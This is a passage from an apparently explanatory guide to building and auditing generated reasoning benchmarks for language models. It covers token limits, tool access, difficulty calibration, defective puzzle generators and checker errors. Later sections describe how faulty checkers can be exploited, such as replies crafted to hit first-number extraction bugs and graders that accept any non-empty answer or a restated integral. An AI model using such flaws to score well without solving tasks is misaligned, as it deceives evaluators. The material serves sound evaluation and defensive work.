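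That may be true, but the average drop isn't firm evidence for it, because it combines tasks whose settings became much harder with tasks whose settings barely changed, stayed the same or became easier. The shortest-path grids grew from at most 8 by 8 cells to as much as 50 by 50, so the model had to read up to 2,500 cells instead of 64. Standard Sudoku has 30 to 50 blanks in both versions, and 4-by-4 Sudoku has fewer blanks in the hard version (6 to 10) than in the easy one (8 to 12). Three tasks have no settings to change. The large drop on code also comes from just two tasks.

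Waugh's results from March 2026 cover newer models. When models had to give the whole solution in one reply, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved 27.3% of the puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting 27.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.0%. The best result on Sudoku was 5 out of 15. These scores can't be compared directly with Reasoning Gym's, because the puzzles are different and come from enthusiasts who make them for other people to solve. The median puzzle had only 100 cells, so the best models of early 2026 could fail on a puzzle without a huge grid. Models released since then probably score higher.

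### Leaving enough room for the answer

Each run has a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may write. For reasoning models, the working and the answer usually both count toward this limit. If the model reaches the limit before answering, the checker finds no answer and records a failure, which looks the same as a failure to solve the problem.

An example training setup for Reasoning Gym limits replies to 2,048 tokens and matrices in the rotation task to 6 by 6. The hard test setting allows matrices up to 50 by 50, or 2,500 numbers. No model could print a matrix that large within 2,048 tokens, however well it understood rotation. In some puzzles, the answer grows much faster than the problem. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

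Time limits have the same effect. GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of Waugh's puzzles with reasoning switched off, then 2.3%, 9.3%, 20.7% and 27.0% at successively higher effort settings. But at the highest setting, 35% of requests failed after one to four hours without returning a reply, which suggests a server timeout. The success rate among the remaining requests was about 42%. If the puzzles that timed out were harder than the rest, the score without timeouts would probably be between 27% and 42%. The problem was worse in Zhang, Chen and Chen's test, where only about 20% of GPT-5's runs finished at 50 variables. GPT-5 got 35% of pairs right at that size, but with so few finished runs, the drop from 79% is weak evidence about its reasoning.

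Before each run, BeyondBench adds up the expected tokens for the prompt and answer, plus a reserve of 15% of the model's token limit. If the total exceeds 85% of that limit, the program shrinks the problem by a fifth and tries again. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the prompt and answer can take up at most 22,400.

This is better than no budget, but reasoning needs vary far more than a fixed reserve allows. In BeyondBench's medium suite, the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote about 15,000 tokens per problem on average, and Qwen2.5-72B wrote about 740. Shrinking problems to fit each model can also give two models different problems under the same label. For a fair comparison, evaluators can set the budget like this:

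1. Generate the instances and count the tokens in the longest correct answer at each level, using each model's own way of splitting text.
2. Run a few instances with the highest limit available and record how long the replies are.
3. Set a limit that covers nearly all of those replies, and drop any level that doesn't fit for every model.
4. Report right, wrong and unfinished answers separately, along with the effort setting.
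5. Rerun some of the unfinished instances with more room.

If accuracy rises in the last step, the limit was part of the problem; otherwise, the model may have been repeating the same reasoning without making progress.

### Deciding whether the model can use tools

A model that can run code can solve the race puzzle by writing a short program that tries all 24 orders. The test then measures whether the model can turn the clues into a formal problem and write a working program. This ability is useful, and perhaps closer to how people use models in practice, but it differs from working out the order in text. With code, increasing the number of runners from four to eight makes the problem hardly any harder, but a clue that is easy to misread causes as much trouble as before.

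Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models on BeyondBench, with 1,000 instances per task variation for open models and 100 per task for proprietary ones. They also ran some models with and without a calculator, code execution and web search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each suite.

| Model | Tools | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 88.4 | 61.6 | 50.3 | 66.8 |
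| GPT-5 | All | 97.3 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 91.7 | 64.4 | 41.4 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | All | 96.1 | 79.7 | 69.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | None | 58.3 | 33.6 | 22.3 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | All | 96.1 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None stated | 93.3 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None stated | 80.5 | 46.2 | 33.4 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None stated | 74.8 | 46.5 | 27.2 | 49.5 |

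The average gives each suite equal weight, however many tasks it has.

Access to tools can reverse a ranking. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-5, which the main leaderboard lists with tools, beats GPT-OSS-120B, the best open model, by 12 points on the hard suite. Without tools, GPT-5 scores 9 points lower than GPT-OSS-120B, which apparently had none. The researchers suggest that proprietary models may lead partly because of factors other than size, possibly including tools, and their figures for GPT-5 support this.

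Tools can also hide differences between models. The three GPT-5 models differ by 29 points on average without tools and by only 2 points with them. A developer who wants to know which of these models reasons best would learn almost nothing from scores obtained with tools.

The label for tool access matters when reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. It scores 56.2% on the hard suite in the leaderboard, which does not mark it as having tools. In the separate tool comparison, it scores 42.1% without tools and 61.2% with all of them, so it isn't clear what the leaderboard figure measures.

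Some tools give feedback without doing the search. Waugh let models make moves one at a time and ask which rule the current board broke. With this feedback, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the same 84 puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 30% on 30 puzzles. These scores partly measure how well a model finds and repairs its own mistakes, often over dozens of turns.

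Running the test both with and without tools is the most informative choice, if resources allow. The logs from the run without tools are worth checking for tool use, since some services give models tools by default. For the run with code, the evaluator should fix the computing time and the available software, because a model with a constraint solver installed has an easier task than one that must write its own.

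### Calibrating the levels

Once the token limit and the tools are fixed, a small pilot can show whether the difficulty levels work:

1. Choose at least five levels of one setting and hold the others constant. Keep the mix of answers the same at every level, so that a default answer can't create a trend.
2. Run a weak and a strong model on a small batch at each level. Record accuracy, solver effort and the length of the prompts and replies.
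3. Discard levels where every model is close to the ceiling or the floor. Below 10% and above 90% are reasonable cut-offs for open answers, but the floor for a question with four options is 25%. Keep one very easy level, because a model that fails there has probably misunderstood the format.
4. Check that accuracy falls as the setting rises.
5. Draw new instances for the real test, since the pilot instances influenced the choice of levels.

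The fourth step can go wrong even in a carefully designed test. Srivastava and colleagues report that GPT-OSS improved from 78.0% to 90.4% on BeyondBench's cryptarithms (sums in which letters stand for digits) as the words got longer, although they state that the benchmark's difficulty rises steadily with its settings. Longer words may add constraints that rule out wrong digits sooner, as extra clauses do in 3-SAT problems past the peak in difficulty. An evaluator who finds a reversal like this should reorder the levels or choose another setting.

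Difficulty levels can also be too far apart. Models in BeyondBench solved 80% to 90% of 4-by-4 Sudokus but fewer than 10% of 9-by-9 ones. Sizes in between, or 9-by-9 grids with only a few blanks, would show where performance starts to fall.

New models will eventually reach the ceiling, and the evaluator will then have to add harder levels. When Stojanovski and colleagues train a model to spell words backwards, their program lengthens the words once the model's success rate passes 70% over 20 training steps. An evaluator could use a similar threshold to decide when to extend a test, but adjusting the level separately for each model would give the models different problems. It is better to give every model the same levels, keep some old levels when adding new ones, and publish the accuracy at each level. Adding a harder level lowers the overall average even if the models haven't changed.

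## Finding invalid, unsolvable and ambiguous instances

Accuracy can also fall at higher difficulty levels because more of the instances are broken, and an evaluator who sees only the scores may mistake a bug in the generator for a weakness in the models.

### Four kinds of defect

An instance is invalid if it has any of these defects:

- It has no solution, although the question assumes that one exists.
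- Several answers fit, but the program stores and accepts only one.
- The stored answer is wrong.
- The text describes a different problem from the one the program solved.

Small changes to the race puzzle can produce all four. Its clues were "Ana beat Ben", "Cal finished directly after Ana", "Dee beat Ben" and "Dee finished first". Without the last clue, both Dee-Ana-Cal-Ben and Ana-Cal-Dee-Ben are possible. The question "Who was second?" is ambiguous because the answer could be Ana or Cal, but "Who was last?" still has one answer, Ben. Whether an instance is valid therefore depends on the question as well as the clues. If the question is about a single fact, the generator can keep a puzzle with several solutions as long as they all give the same answer.

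Adding "Ben was not last" to the three remaining clues means no order satisfies all four. Any three of them can be true together, so comparing the clues in pairs wouldn't reveal the contradiction.

Suppose instead that the puzzle has its original four clues, but the template drops the word "directly" from "Cal finished directly after Ana". The solver still uses the full clue and finds one order. A reader finds two, because Dee, Ana, Ben, Cal now fits as well. In a different case, if a bug saved Ana, Cal, Dee, Ben as the answer to the original puzzle, the stored answer would be wrong.

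In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme, in which a problem should be well defined, be feasible and have a correct answer. They checked the output of three earlier methods for rewriting mathematics problems and found that wrong answers were the most common defect. At least 93% of the rewritten problems were feasible and at least 96% were well defined, but the stored answer was correct for only 87% to 95% of the problems based on GSM8K and 80% to 87% of those based on MATH, a harder set.

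Many kinds of tests have defects, not only generated ones. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks of many kinds and reported major issues in 25.7% of them. Mathematics had the lowest rate, at 13.2%. Puzzles written for people also have defects. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) excluded 8 of 77 published puzzles as defective, 7 of them because the clues allowed more than one solution.

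### The Reasoning Core audit

The most detailed check of published generators is an audit in *Reasoning Core* (August 2026), which looked for defects in two ways. First, GPT-5.5, and later GPT-5.6, read the source code, sample problems, reference answers and scorers. Second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, tried sample problems with reasoning switched off. These problems came from the two lowest difficulty levels, so that errors would be easy to identify. Any case that didn't get full credit went to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7, and then to a person.

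The researchers reproduced each confirmed failure by hand, reduced it to a minimal example and wrote a test for it. They did not accept any model's output as proof.

The sampling method can't detect a wrong reference answer if Haiku makes the same mistake, or a scorer that accepts everything, because Haiku loses no credit in either case. It also misses defects that appear only at higher levels. The source code review has to catch these defects.

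The audit confirmed material defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym generators and in nine generators from SynLogic, a collection of logic games for training models. It counted only defects that affect the default settings. Four of the 13 Reasoning Gym generators have scoring faults, which the next section covers. The rest have wrong answers, impossible problems or misleading text.

The audit is good evidence that published generators can contain serious errors, but weak evidence about which library has the fewest. The researchers also found subtle failures in their own generators, but fixed them during development until the final reviews found no more material problems. They audited the other collections afterwards, and describe those audits as neither independent nor blinded. Later versions of Reasoning Gym and SynLogic may also have fixed some of the defects.

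The totals also depend on what counts as a defect. Six more Reasoning Gym generators store one answer without establishing that it is the only valid one. For example, one gives the model a text encrypted by shifting every letter, but doesn't give the size of the shift. The audit excludes these six because a more general scorer could accept other valid answers. But Reasoning Gym's own scorers reject those answers, so 19 generators are affected for anyone who uses the library as published. Ten SynLogic generators also fail to ensure a unique solution.

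### What went wrong in the generators

In Reasoning Gym's `syllogism` task, the solver must decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises. The argument "All cats are mammals. All dogs are mammals. Therefore, all cats are dogs" commits the fallacy of the undistributed middle. Neither premise covers all mammals, so the shared term, "mammals", doesn't connect cats with dogs. The program checks the terms in the conclusion but omits the rule about the shared term, so it labels arguments with this fallacy as valid.

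Suppose Maria is married to Tom, and Ruth is Tom's mother. If the question is what Maria is to Ruth, the right answer is "daughter-in-law", but the `family_relationships` generator stores "mother-in-law" because in this case it looks up the relationship in the wrong direction.

The `simple_geometry` task gives all but one of the angles of a convex polygon and asks for the last one. The generator checks only that the missing angle is positive, so it would accept a four-sided figure with angles of 50, 60 and 40 degrees. The angles must total 360 degrees, which makes the fourth 210, but every angle in a convex polygon must be less than 180. The task still counts 210 as the correct answer, so a model that points out the contradiction instead gets no credit.

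In Minesweeper, each revealed number counts the mines in the neighbouring cells. The task in SynLogic's `minesweeper` is to list every hidden cell that must contain a mine, but its program applies only the simplest rule: if the number of missing mines equals the number of hidden neighbours, all those neighbours are mines. Suppose a revealed 1 touches two hidden cells, and a revealed 2 touches the same two cells and a third. The first two cells contain exactly one mine between them, so the third must contain the other. The simple rule misses this mine, so the stored list can be incomplete. The program's check for a unique answer passes if the rule finds at least one mine anywhere.

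**Futoshiki.** This puzzle is a grid in which each number appears once in every row and column, with "<" and ">" signs between some neighbouring cells. SynLogic's generator fills the grid correctly but then draws each sign at random without looking at the numbers. Neighbouring cells always hold different numbers, so exactly one of the two signs is right, and the program picks it with probability 1/2. With the default four signs, the probability that all of them agree with the stored grid is

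(1/2)^4 = 1/16 = 6.25%.

In the other 15 out of 16 puzzles, the stored grid breaks at least one of the displayed rules. Some of those puzzles may still have a solution, but it can't be the stored one.

Here are some of the other confirmed defects:

| Library | Generator | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | `calendar_arithmetic` | A period can run into the next year, but the text prints the first year for both dates |
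| Reasoning Gym | `rectangle_count` | The stored answer counts the rectangles the program drew, but overlaps can form more |
| Reasoning Gym | `aiw` | One template describes a woman's siblings, then asks about the brother of a man with no stated connection to the family |
| Reasoning Gym | `power_function` | The text shows −2² without brackets, which normally means −4, but the program squares −2 and stores 4 |
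| SynLogic | `star_placement_puzzle` | The stored solution to the default puzzle has two stars touching diagonally, which the rules forbid |
| SynLogic | `object_properties` | Some questions ask about the smell or colour of objects when the text gives only their size and material |
| SynLogic | `time_sequence` | The text puts someone in a time zone one hour ahead, but the program only blocks the last hour of that person's workday |
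| SynLogic | `boolean_expressions` | The "true" facts include the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space |

In most of these cases, the program calculates correctly from information that differs from what the model receives, so a solver can't detect the mismatch by itself.

A separate group found similar problems in a third collection, Enigmata, which has 36 puzzle families. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, had to repair it before training models on it. One of its puzzles is the fifteen-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Two sign errors in the check for solvable boards let through 3,070 unsolvable boards out of 6,024, or 51%. Half of all possible arrangements are unsolvable, so the check did no better than choosing boards at random.

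Xu and colleagues also found that 27.2% of the stored solutions for Countdown broke the problem text's rule that every intermediate result had to be a positive whole number. They removed that rule. They discarded the crossword family, partly because only 2.8% of the training crosswords had a real word for every entry. The reference answers in the minesweeper family left out some of the mines, as SynLogic's did.

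### How to check a generator

No single check catches every kind of defect, so it makes sense to run several, starting with the cheapest:

1. Test each stored answer against the rules of its own problem.
2. Solve the problem, exclude the solution found and solve again, to see whether there is another.
3. Write a second solver independently and compare the answers.
4. Compare the rendered text with the formal problem.
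5. Have models answer a sample, and have a person review every disagreement with the reference answer.
6. Turn each confirmed defect into a regression test, which runs again whenever the code changes.

The first check requires only code that implements the rules. Running it on a single futoshiki puzzle would have exposed SynLogic's error with probability 15/16.

The second is the uniqueness test. For the race puzzle without "Dee finished first", the solver might return Dee, Ana, Cal, Ben, which means d = 1, a = 2, c = 3 and b = 4. The program then adds a constraint that excludes exactly this solution:

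d ≠ 1 or a ≠ 2 or c ≠ 3 or b ≠ 4.

The solver now returns Ana, Cal, Dee, Ben, so the puzzle has more than one solution. With the fourth clue restored, the second run finds no other order, which proves that the first solution was the only one. If the question is just "Who was last?", the program should exclude that answer rather than the whole order. Adding b ≠ 4 to the three clues leaves no solution, so Ben is the only possible answer.

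The second run often takes longer than the first, because the solver has to rule out every alternative. If it runs out of time, the result is unknown and the instance shouldn't go into the test. Discarding slow instances can make the test easier, though, so evaluators should record how many they discard at each level.

*EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether each of 600 puzzles hidden in stories has exactly one solution. It also deletes each clue in turn and confirms that a second solution appears, so every clue is necessary. But these proofs cover only the formal puzzle underneath the story. The model receives fragments of a fictional shipping record and has to work out the question, using outside facts such as when penicillin was discovered. A solver can't show that a careful reader would arrive at the same question.

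For tasks about continuing a pattern, the uniqueness test works only if the program defines which patterns are allowed. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16 if each number doubles, or with 14 if the gaps are 2, 4 and 6. *Reasoning Core* searches a limited language of formulas and uses the simplest one that fits, provided no other is equally simple. Xu and colleagues removed 499 problems from Enigmata because their examples did not determine a unique answer.

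#### What a second solver can catch

A second solver is most useful if it works differently from the first. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* checked its logic-grid puzzles with a solver written for such grids and with a general solver for true-or-false formulas. For all 12 puzzle-question pairs in one part of the study, both solvers found exactly one solution, and the stored answer matched it.

The syllogism error is a good example of what this could catch. Instead of applying rules about terms, a second program could look for a counterexample. Three terms such as "cat", "dog" and "mammal" divide everything into eight groups, from things that are all three to things that are none of them. Each group is either empty or not, so there are only 2^8 = 256 cases to check. An argument is invalid if the premises are true and the conclusion is false in at least one case. A world with one cat that is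 a mammal and not a dog, and nothing else, is enough to refute "all cats are dogs". (The evaluator first has to decide whether "all dogs" implies that dogs exist. If it does, the world needs a dog as well.)

Two solvers can still return the same wrong answer if both start from the same wrong formal problem, so the fourth check has to start from the text.

#### Comparing the text with the formal problem

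If templates produce the text, a separate program can read the sentences back into constraints and compare these with the originals. It should have no access to the generator's internal data. It would then compute the answer to a calendar problem from the printed dates, and could not derive an answer about a smell that the text never mentions.

Problems written in free text are harder to check. For LLMEval-Logic, a Chinese logic benchmark, people write each problem from an everyday situation and pair it with a formal version. The Z3 solver checks which statements are possible, which are necessary and which solutions exist. Handwritten checklists then test whether the formal version keeps the problem's logical relations, constraints and question, because a wrong formal version can still lead to the right answer.

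Zhou and colleagues check the answers more strictly, keeping a rewritten problem only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of its answer. Before that, a language model compares the problem's text with its formal statement three times, and one doubtful verdict is enough to reject the pair. They report that all the problems they kept were well defined, feasible and correctly answered. But Lean verified only the proofs, so the match between text and formal statement still depended on a language model's judgment.

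The filter produced a usable problem for 88% of the originals from GSM8K and 59% of those from MATH. So few problems from harder sets passed that the researchers left those sets out. An evaluator who accepts only what a prover can prove will therefore get a clean test that lacks many of the hardest problems.

#### Using models as reviewers

Models are useful for finding suspicious instances, but a clean result from a small review doesn't prove much. For *DecisionPivot* (2026), two AI reviewers answered 65 generated problems without seeing the reference answers, and their answers matched all 65. They also flagged two problems as possibly ambiguous. Even if the reviewers never miss an error and the sample is random, 65 correct reference answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 4.5%. A sample that size could easily miss a defect that affects only one unusual case, such as parents-in-law.

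If several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the reference may well be wrong. If they all give different answers, the problem may just be hard. Either way, a person has to decide whether the reference is wrong, since models can share a mistake.

Passing automated tests isn't enough to show that an instance is valid. Every *Reasoning Core* generator has a built-in check that the text isn't empty, that the stored answer gets full credit, and that unrelated answers don't all get credit. *Reasoning Core* states that these tests don't establish that the answers are right or unique. A futoshiki puzzle with a faulty stored grid would pass them if the scorer only compared the reply with that grid.

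### How defects change scores

If a share d of the reference answers is wrong, even a perfect solver can legitimately score only about 1 − d. With 10% wrong answers, the maximum is about 90%, and a chart of results may appear to show that models have reached the limit of their ability.

The effect on other models depends on the type of answer. For open answers, a model rarely matches a wrong reference by accident, so a model with a true accuracy of a scores about a(1 − d). For yes-or-no questions, a model that makes a mistake will match a wrong reference, so its score is

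a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d.

With d = 10%, true accuracies of 100% and 60% become 90% and 54% on open questions, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 36. On yes-or-no questions they become 90% and 58%, a gap of 32 points. These formulas assume that the model's mistakes are independent of the defects. If a model makes the same logical error as the syllogism program, it can outscore a model that reasons correctly.

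If two answers fit an ambiguous instance equally well and the checker accepts only one, a perfect solver gets about half of such instances right. Running more instances doesn't average out the error.

Defects can also produce a false trend. In SynLogic's futoshiki, a perfect solver would match at most 6.25% of the stored grids with four signs, 1.6% with six random signs and 0.4% with eight. Measured accuracy would fall as the puzzles became more complex, even though the solver never made a mistake. The evaluator should therefore check for defects at each difficulty level.

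Some defects raise scores instead. In Enigmata's fifteen-puzzle, a program that always answered "no solution" earned about half of the available credit.

#### Why not drop every problem that all models fail?

Removing every problem that no model solves also removes valid ones that are too hard for current models. For *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians wrote new research-level problems, and 124 of the 340 in the hardest set were left unsolved by every tested model. Dropping those 124 would raise Gemini-3-Pro's score from 30.4% to about 48% and GPT-5's from 26.4% to about 42%. The ranking would stay the same, but the test would lose problems that could distinguish a better model from current ones.

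Checking only failures also biases the score upwards, because the evaluator removes defects that lost models points but never finds the ones that gave them points. It is better to check a random sample of all instances as well as those every model failed, and to remove an instance only after confirming a specific defect. If the generator caused the defect, other instances probably have it too, so the evaluator should fix the code, generate a new set and rerun the models.

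### Problems that are unsolvable on purpose

An unsolvable instance is valid if the evaluator knows it is unsolvable and treats "no solution" as the correct answer. Such instances test whether a model can detect a contradiction. If an evaluator includes an unsolvable instance by accident, a model that correctly answers "no solution" is marked wrong. This happened with some River Crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which a later section discusses.

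The generator needs proof that no solution exists. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained this proof differently for each task. For Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their program tried every possible expression, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. For mazes, it blocked a junction that every route passed through, then searched the maze to confirm that no route remained. For routes that must visit every point in a network once, it removed important connections and used a solver to check that no such route remained.

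They also made unsolvable versions of problems from AIME, a mathematics contest. No program could prove those unsolvable, so a language model inserted the contradictions, models checked them and people verified the final test set. In total, the test has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems. The table shows the average percentage of correct responses, with equal weight given to each of the six puzzle sets.

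| Model | Solvable puzzles | Unsolvable puzzles | Solvable mathematics | Unsolvable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 43.2 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after extra training | 69.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 40.4 |

The best models of late 2025 were therefore good at recognising impossible puzzles, but they usually missed contradictions in mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a model can often calculate an answer to a contest problem without using the two conflicting statements. The mathematics labels are also less certain than the puzzle labels.

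A model's ability to recognise unsolvable problems depends a lot on its training. Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B extra training on solvable and unsolvable problems, with a penalty for calling a solvable problem unsolvable, and its results improved on both. Models trained without unsolvable examples did not learn to detect them. *TSLM* (2026) reports a similar result on 100 impossible Game of 24 problems. A model trained to search through a tree of options recognised 97 as impossible, while models trained only on solved examples almost always invented solutions.

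#### Detecting contradictions or guessing

A score on unsolvable problems means little without the matching score on solvable ones. The small model Qwen3-1.7B gave the correct response to 85.6% of the unsolvable mazes in the easy set but solved none of the solvable ones, so it may have been calling most mazes unsolvable.

Other models make the opposite error and treat unsolvable instances as solvable. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that Llama3-70B, an older model, claimed to have a solution for 80% of the true-or-false formulas that had none. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested agents that write or carry out plans. They recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) and wrongly gave up on a solvable task once in 1,440 attempts. Agents that planned in advance made 22 of these detections, more than half of them on a single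 task in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. The study had only ten impossible tasks and included models as old as GPT-4o, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

The wording of the prompt can also change the result. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models an explicit option to answer that no solution exists. Without that option, accuracy on impossible problems collapsed for most models. GPT-5.2 largely avoided this drop with 10 items per problem but not with 30. The study concludes that models tend to declare a problem impossible when it seems hard, whether or not they have found a contradiction.

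Both versions of the prompt can be useful. If the prompt offers the option to answer that a problem is unsolvable, the test measures whether a model can distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Leaving the option out also tests whether the model will object to a flawed task without being invited to. The evaluator must use the same wording for solvable and unsolvable instances, because an option that appears only with the unsolvable ones reveals the answer.

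Solvable and unsolvable instances should also look alike. Zhang, Chen and Chen built unsolvable 3-SAT formulas with only 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable. Formulas in that range are usually solvable, so a model can't use the ratio of clauses to variables to recognise the unsolvable ones. They built the formulas in 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables, and used a solver to discard every formula that had a solution.

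A generator can also control how hard a contradiction is to find. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* measures the smallest number of clues that together rule out a false claim. In the race, ruling out "Ben was not last" takes three clues: "Ana beat Ben", "Cal finished directly after Ana" and "Dee beat Ben". Adding the clue "Ana beat Cal" would not change that number, but adding "Ben finished last" would reduce it to one and make the unsolvable version much easier to spot.

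Asking a model to explain why a problem is flawed makes guessing less useful. Son and colleagues collected 99 problems that they had rejected from their main test because of contradictions, missing assumptions or several possible answers. A model got credit only if it identified the flaw. GLM-5 scored highest at 49.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 43.8%, GPT-5 at 43.1% and Gemini-3-Pro at 41.4%. GLM-5 solved only 9.6% of the problems in the hardest set, so noticing flawed problems and solving difficult ones don't necessarily go together.

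A program can grade a model's reason for calling a generated puzzle unsolvable. The model lists the clues it identifies as contradictory, and a solver checks whether those clues alone have no solution. A model that lists every clue would pass this check without finding the conflict, so the evaluator should confine the contradiction to a few clues and give full credit only if removing any one of the listed clues makes the rest consistent.

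## Writing a checker that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones

A checker can reject a right answer (a false rejection) or accept a wrong one (a false acceptance), even if every instance is valid. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that programs that compare a reply with a stored answer mostly make false rejections, while language models acting as judges mostly make false acceptances, though both patterns have exceptions.

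### From the reply to the verdict

Suppose a model gives this answer to the race puzzle:

> My first guess was Dee, Ana, Ben, Cal, but Cal finished directly after Ana. Final answer: dee, ana, cal, ben.

The checker has to extract the answer from the reply, parse it into data (for example, a list of four names), normalise it by removing differences that don't matter, and judge the result. It can go wrong at any of these stages.

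If a reply lists some names and then revises the list, a checker that extracts the first list would grade the abandoned guess. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built deliberately faulty checkers to measure errors like this. On simple arithmetic, a checker that took the first number in the reply accepted 100 of 120 wrong replies. Requiring a marker such as "Final answer:" reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. Ray designed the replies to exploit such bugs, so ordinary replies would probably trigger them less often.

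Ray also tried Math-Verify, a popular open-source checker, and it accepted 10 of 60 replies that Ray counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether an unmarked answer is wrong depends on the instructions, so the prompt should state exactly what format the checker needs.

Parsing fails when a reply contains a clear answer in a form the program can't read. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of AI for recruitment, models had to put a verdict inside JSON, a standard format for structured data. Only 298 of MiniMax-M3's 872 replies were readable as JSON, so the model could score at most 34% on verdicts. But a simple text search found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 70% of those verdicts were correct.

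Normalisation should treat "dee" and "Dee" as the same and ignore a final full stop, but it can also remove too much. Sorting the names alphabetically is sensible if the question is who took part in the race. If the question is who finished where, sorting makes all 24 orders identical, so any reply that lists all four names passes.

### Format failures on ZebraLogic

ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles whose answers are tables of houses, people and their attributes. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on some of these puzzles and tested it on 700 others, of which it failed 184. In 40 of these failures it produced no usable output, in 35 it changed a column heading (for example, "Sport" instead of "FavoriteSport"), and in 9 the rows had too few columns.

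The error categories total 193, nine more than the number of failures, so the researchers probably counted the nine malformed tables twice. Either way, format problems affected 41% to 46% of the failed puzzles. The limit of 8,192 tokens per reply may also have caused some of the missing answers. If all 35 tables with a changed heading were otherwise correct, accepting them would raise the model's score from 73.7% to 78.7%.

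Mismatched names can cause failures even when a solver does the reasoning. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) pairs a small model with a constraint solver, and 65% of its 248 failures on ZebraLogic came from names that didn't match the ones declared for the puzzle. Another 24% came from output that stopped too early.

Evaluators treat unreadable replies in different ways:

- *LeanReviewBench* (2026) counts them as failures when it calculates accuracy.
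- *Stargazer* (2026), a test of fitting models to simulated astronomical data, tries to repair broken JSON before grading.
- *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) asks the model again and leaves out replies that it can't read.

Leaving replies out makes comparisons between models unreliable. The medical study had 626 readable trials for GPT 5.1 but only 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the missing trials may have been harder than average.

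Reporting format and content separately, as *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) does, is more informative. In one part of that test, only 22 of 30 replies followed the format fully, but the evaluators could score the content of all 30. For a generated test, the main score could count every unreadable reply as a failure, and a second score could accept any reply that contains one unambiguous answer. A large gap between the two would show that the model has trouble with the format.

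### Exact match, equivalence and execution

There are three main ways to judge an answer:

| Method | What the program does | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the normalised reply with the stored answer | There is one right answer with one written form, such as a whole number or a name |
| Equivalence | Tests whether two expressions mean the same, such as 1/2 and 0.5 | There is one right answer with several written forms |
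| Execution or simulation | Runs the program, carries out the plan or tests the grid against the rules | Several different answers can be right |

Many false rejections come from using exact match on a task with several right answers. In Reasoning Gym's `survo` task, for example, the numbers in each row and column of a grid must add up to a stated total. Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 have to fill a 2-by-2 grid whose rows both add up to 5 and whose columns add up to 4 and 6. The rows can be 1, 4 and 3, 2, with either row on top. The program stores one of these grids and compares the reply with it cell by cell, so it would reject the other. A checker that only added up the rows and columns and confirmed that each number appears once would accept both.

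The audit in *Reasoning Core* found the same fault in `codeio`, where the model has to find an input that makes a program produce a given output. If the program squares a number and the output is 9, both 3 and −3 are right. The checker accepts only the stored input because it never runs the program on the model's input.

Both tasks are among the six that the audit left out of its count of major defects. It did count these four scoring faults in Reasoning Gym:

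- **`game_of_life_halting`:** The answer is "True" or "False", and the checker converts both the reply and the stored answer with Python's `bool` function. That function turns any non-empty text into the value true, including the word "False". Every non-empty reply therefore gets full credit.
- **`boxnet`:** The model has to plan how several agents move boxes without getting in each other's way. The checker carries out the moves one at a time, silently skips illegal ones and gives credit for the share of boxes delivered. A plan full of impossible moves can still get full marks.
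- **`tsumego`:** The model has to find a capturing move in the board game Go. The generator adds a random stone after choosing the answer, and then checks only that the stored move is still legal. The move may no longer capture anything, but the checker accepts no other.
- **`intermediate_integration`:** The checker differentiates the reply and compares the result with the original function. For some problems, the stored "solution" is just the integral from the question, left unsolved. Differentiating it gives back the original function, so a model that only restates the question could pass.

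The faults in `boxnet` and `intermediate_integration` show that a checker that executes an answer can still accept a wrong one if it enforces only some of the task's rules. The checker for `boxnet` should stop at the first illegal move, test for conflicts between agents that move at the same time, and measure the plan's length if the prompt asks for an efficient plan. The checker for `intermediate_integration` should reject any reply that still contains an integral sign.

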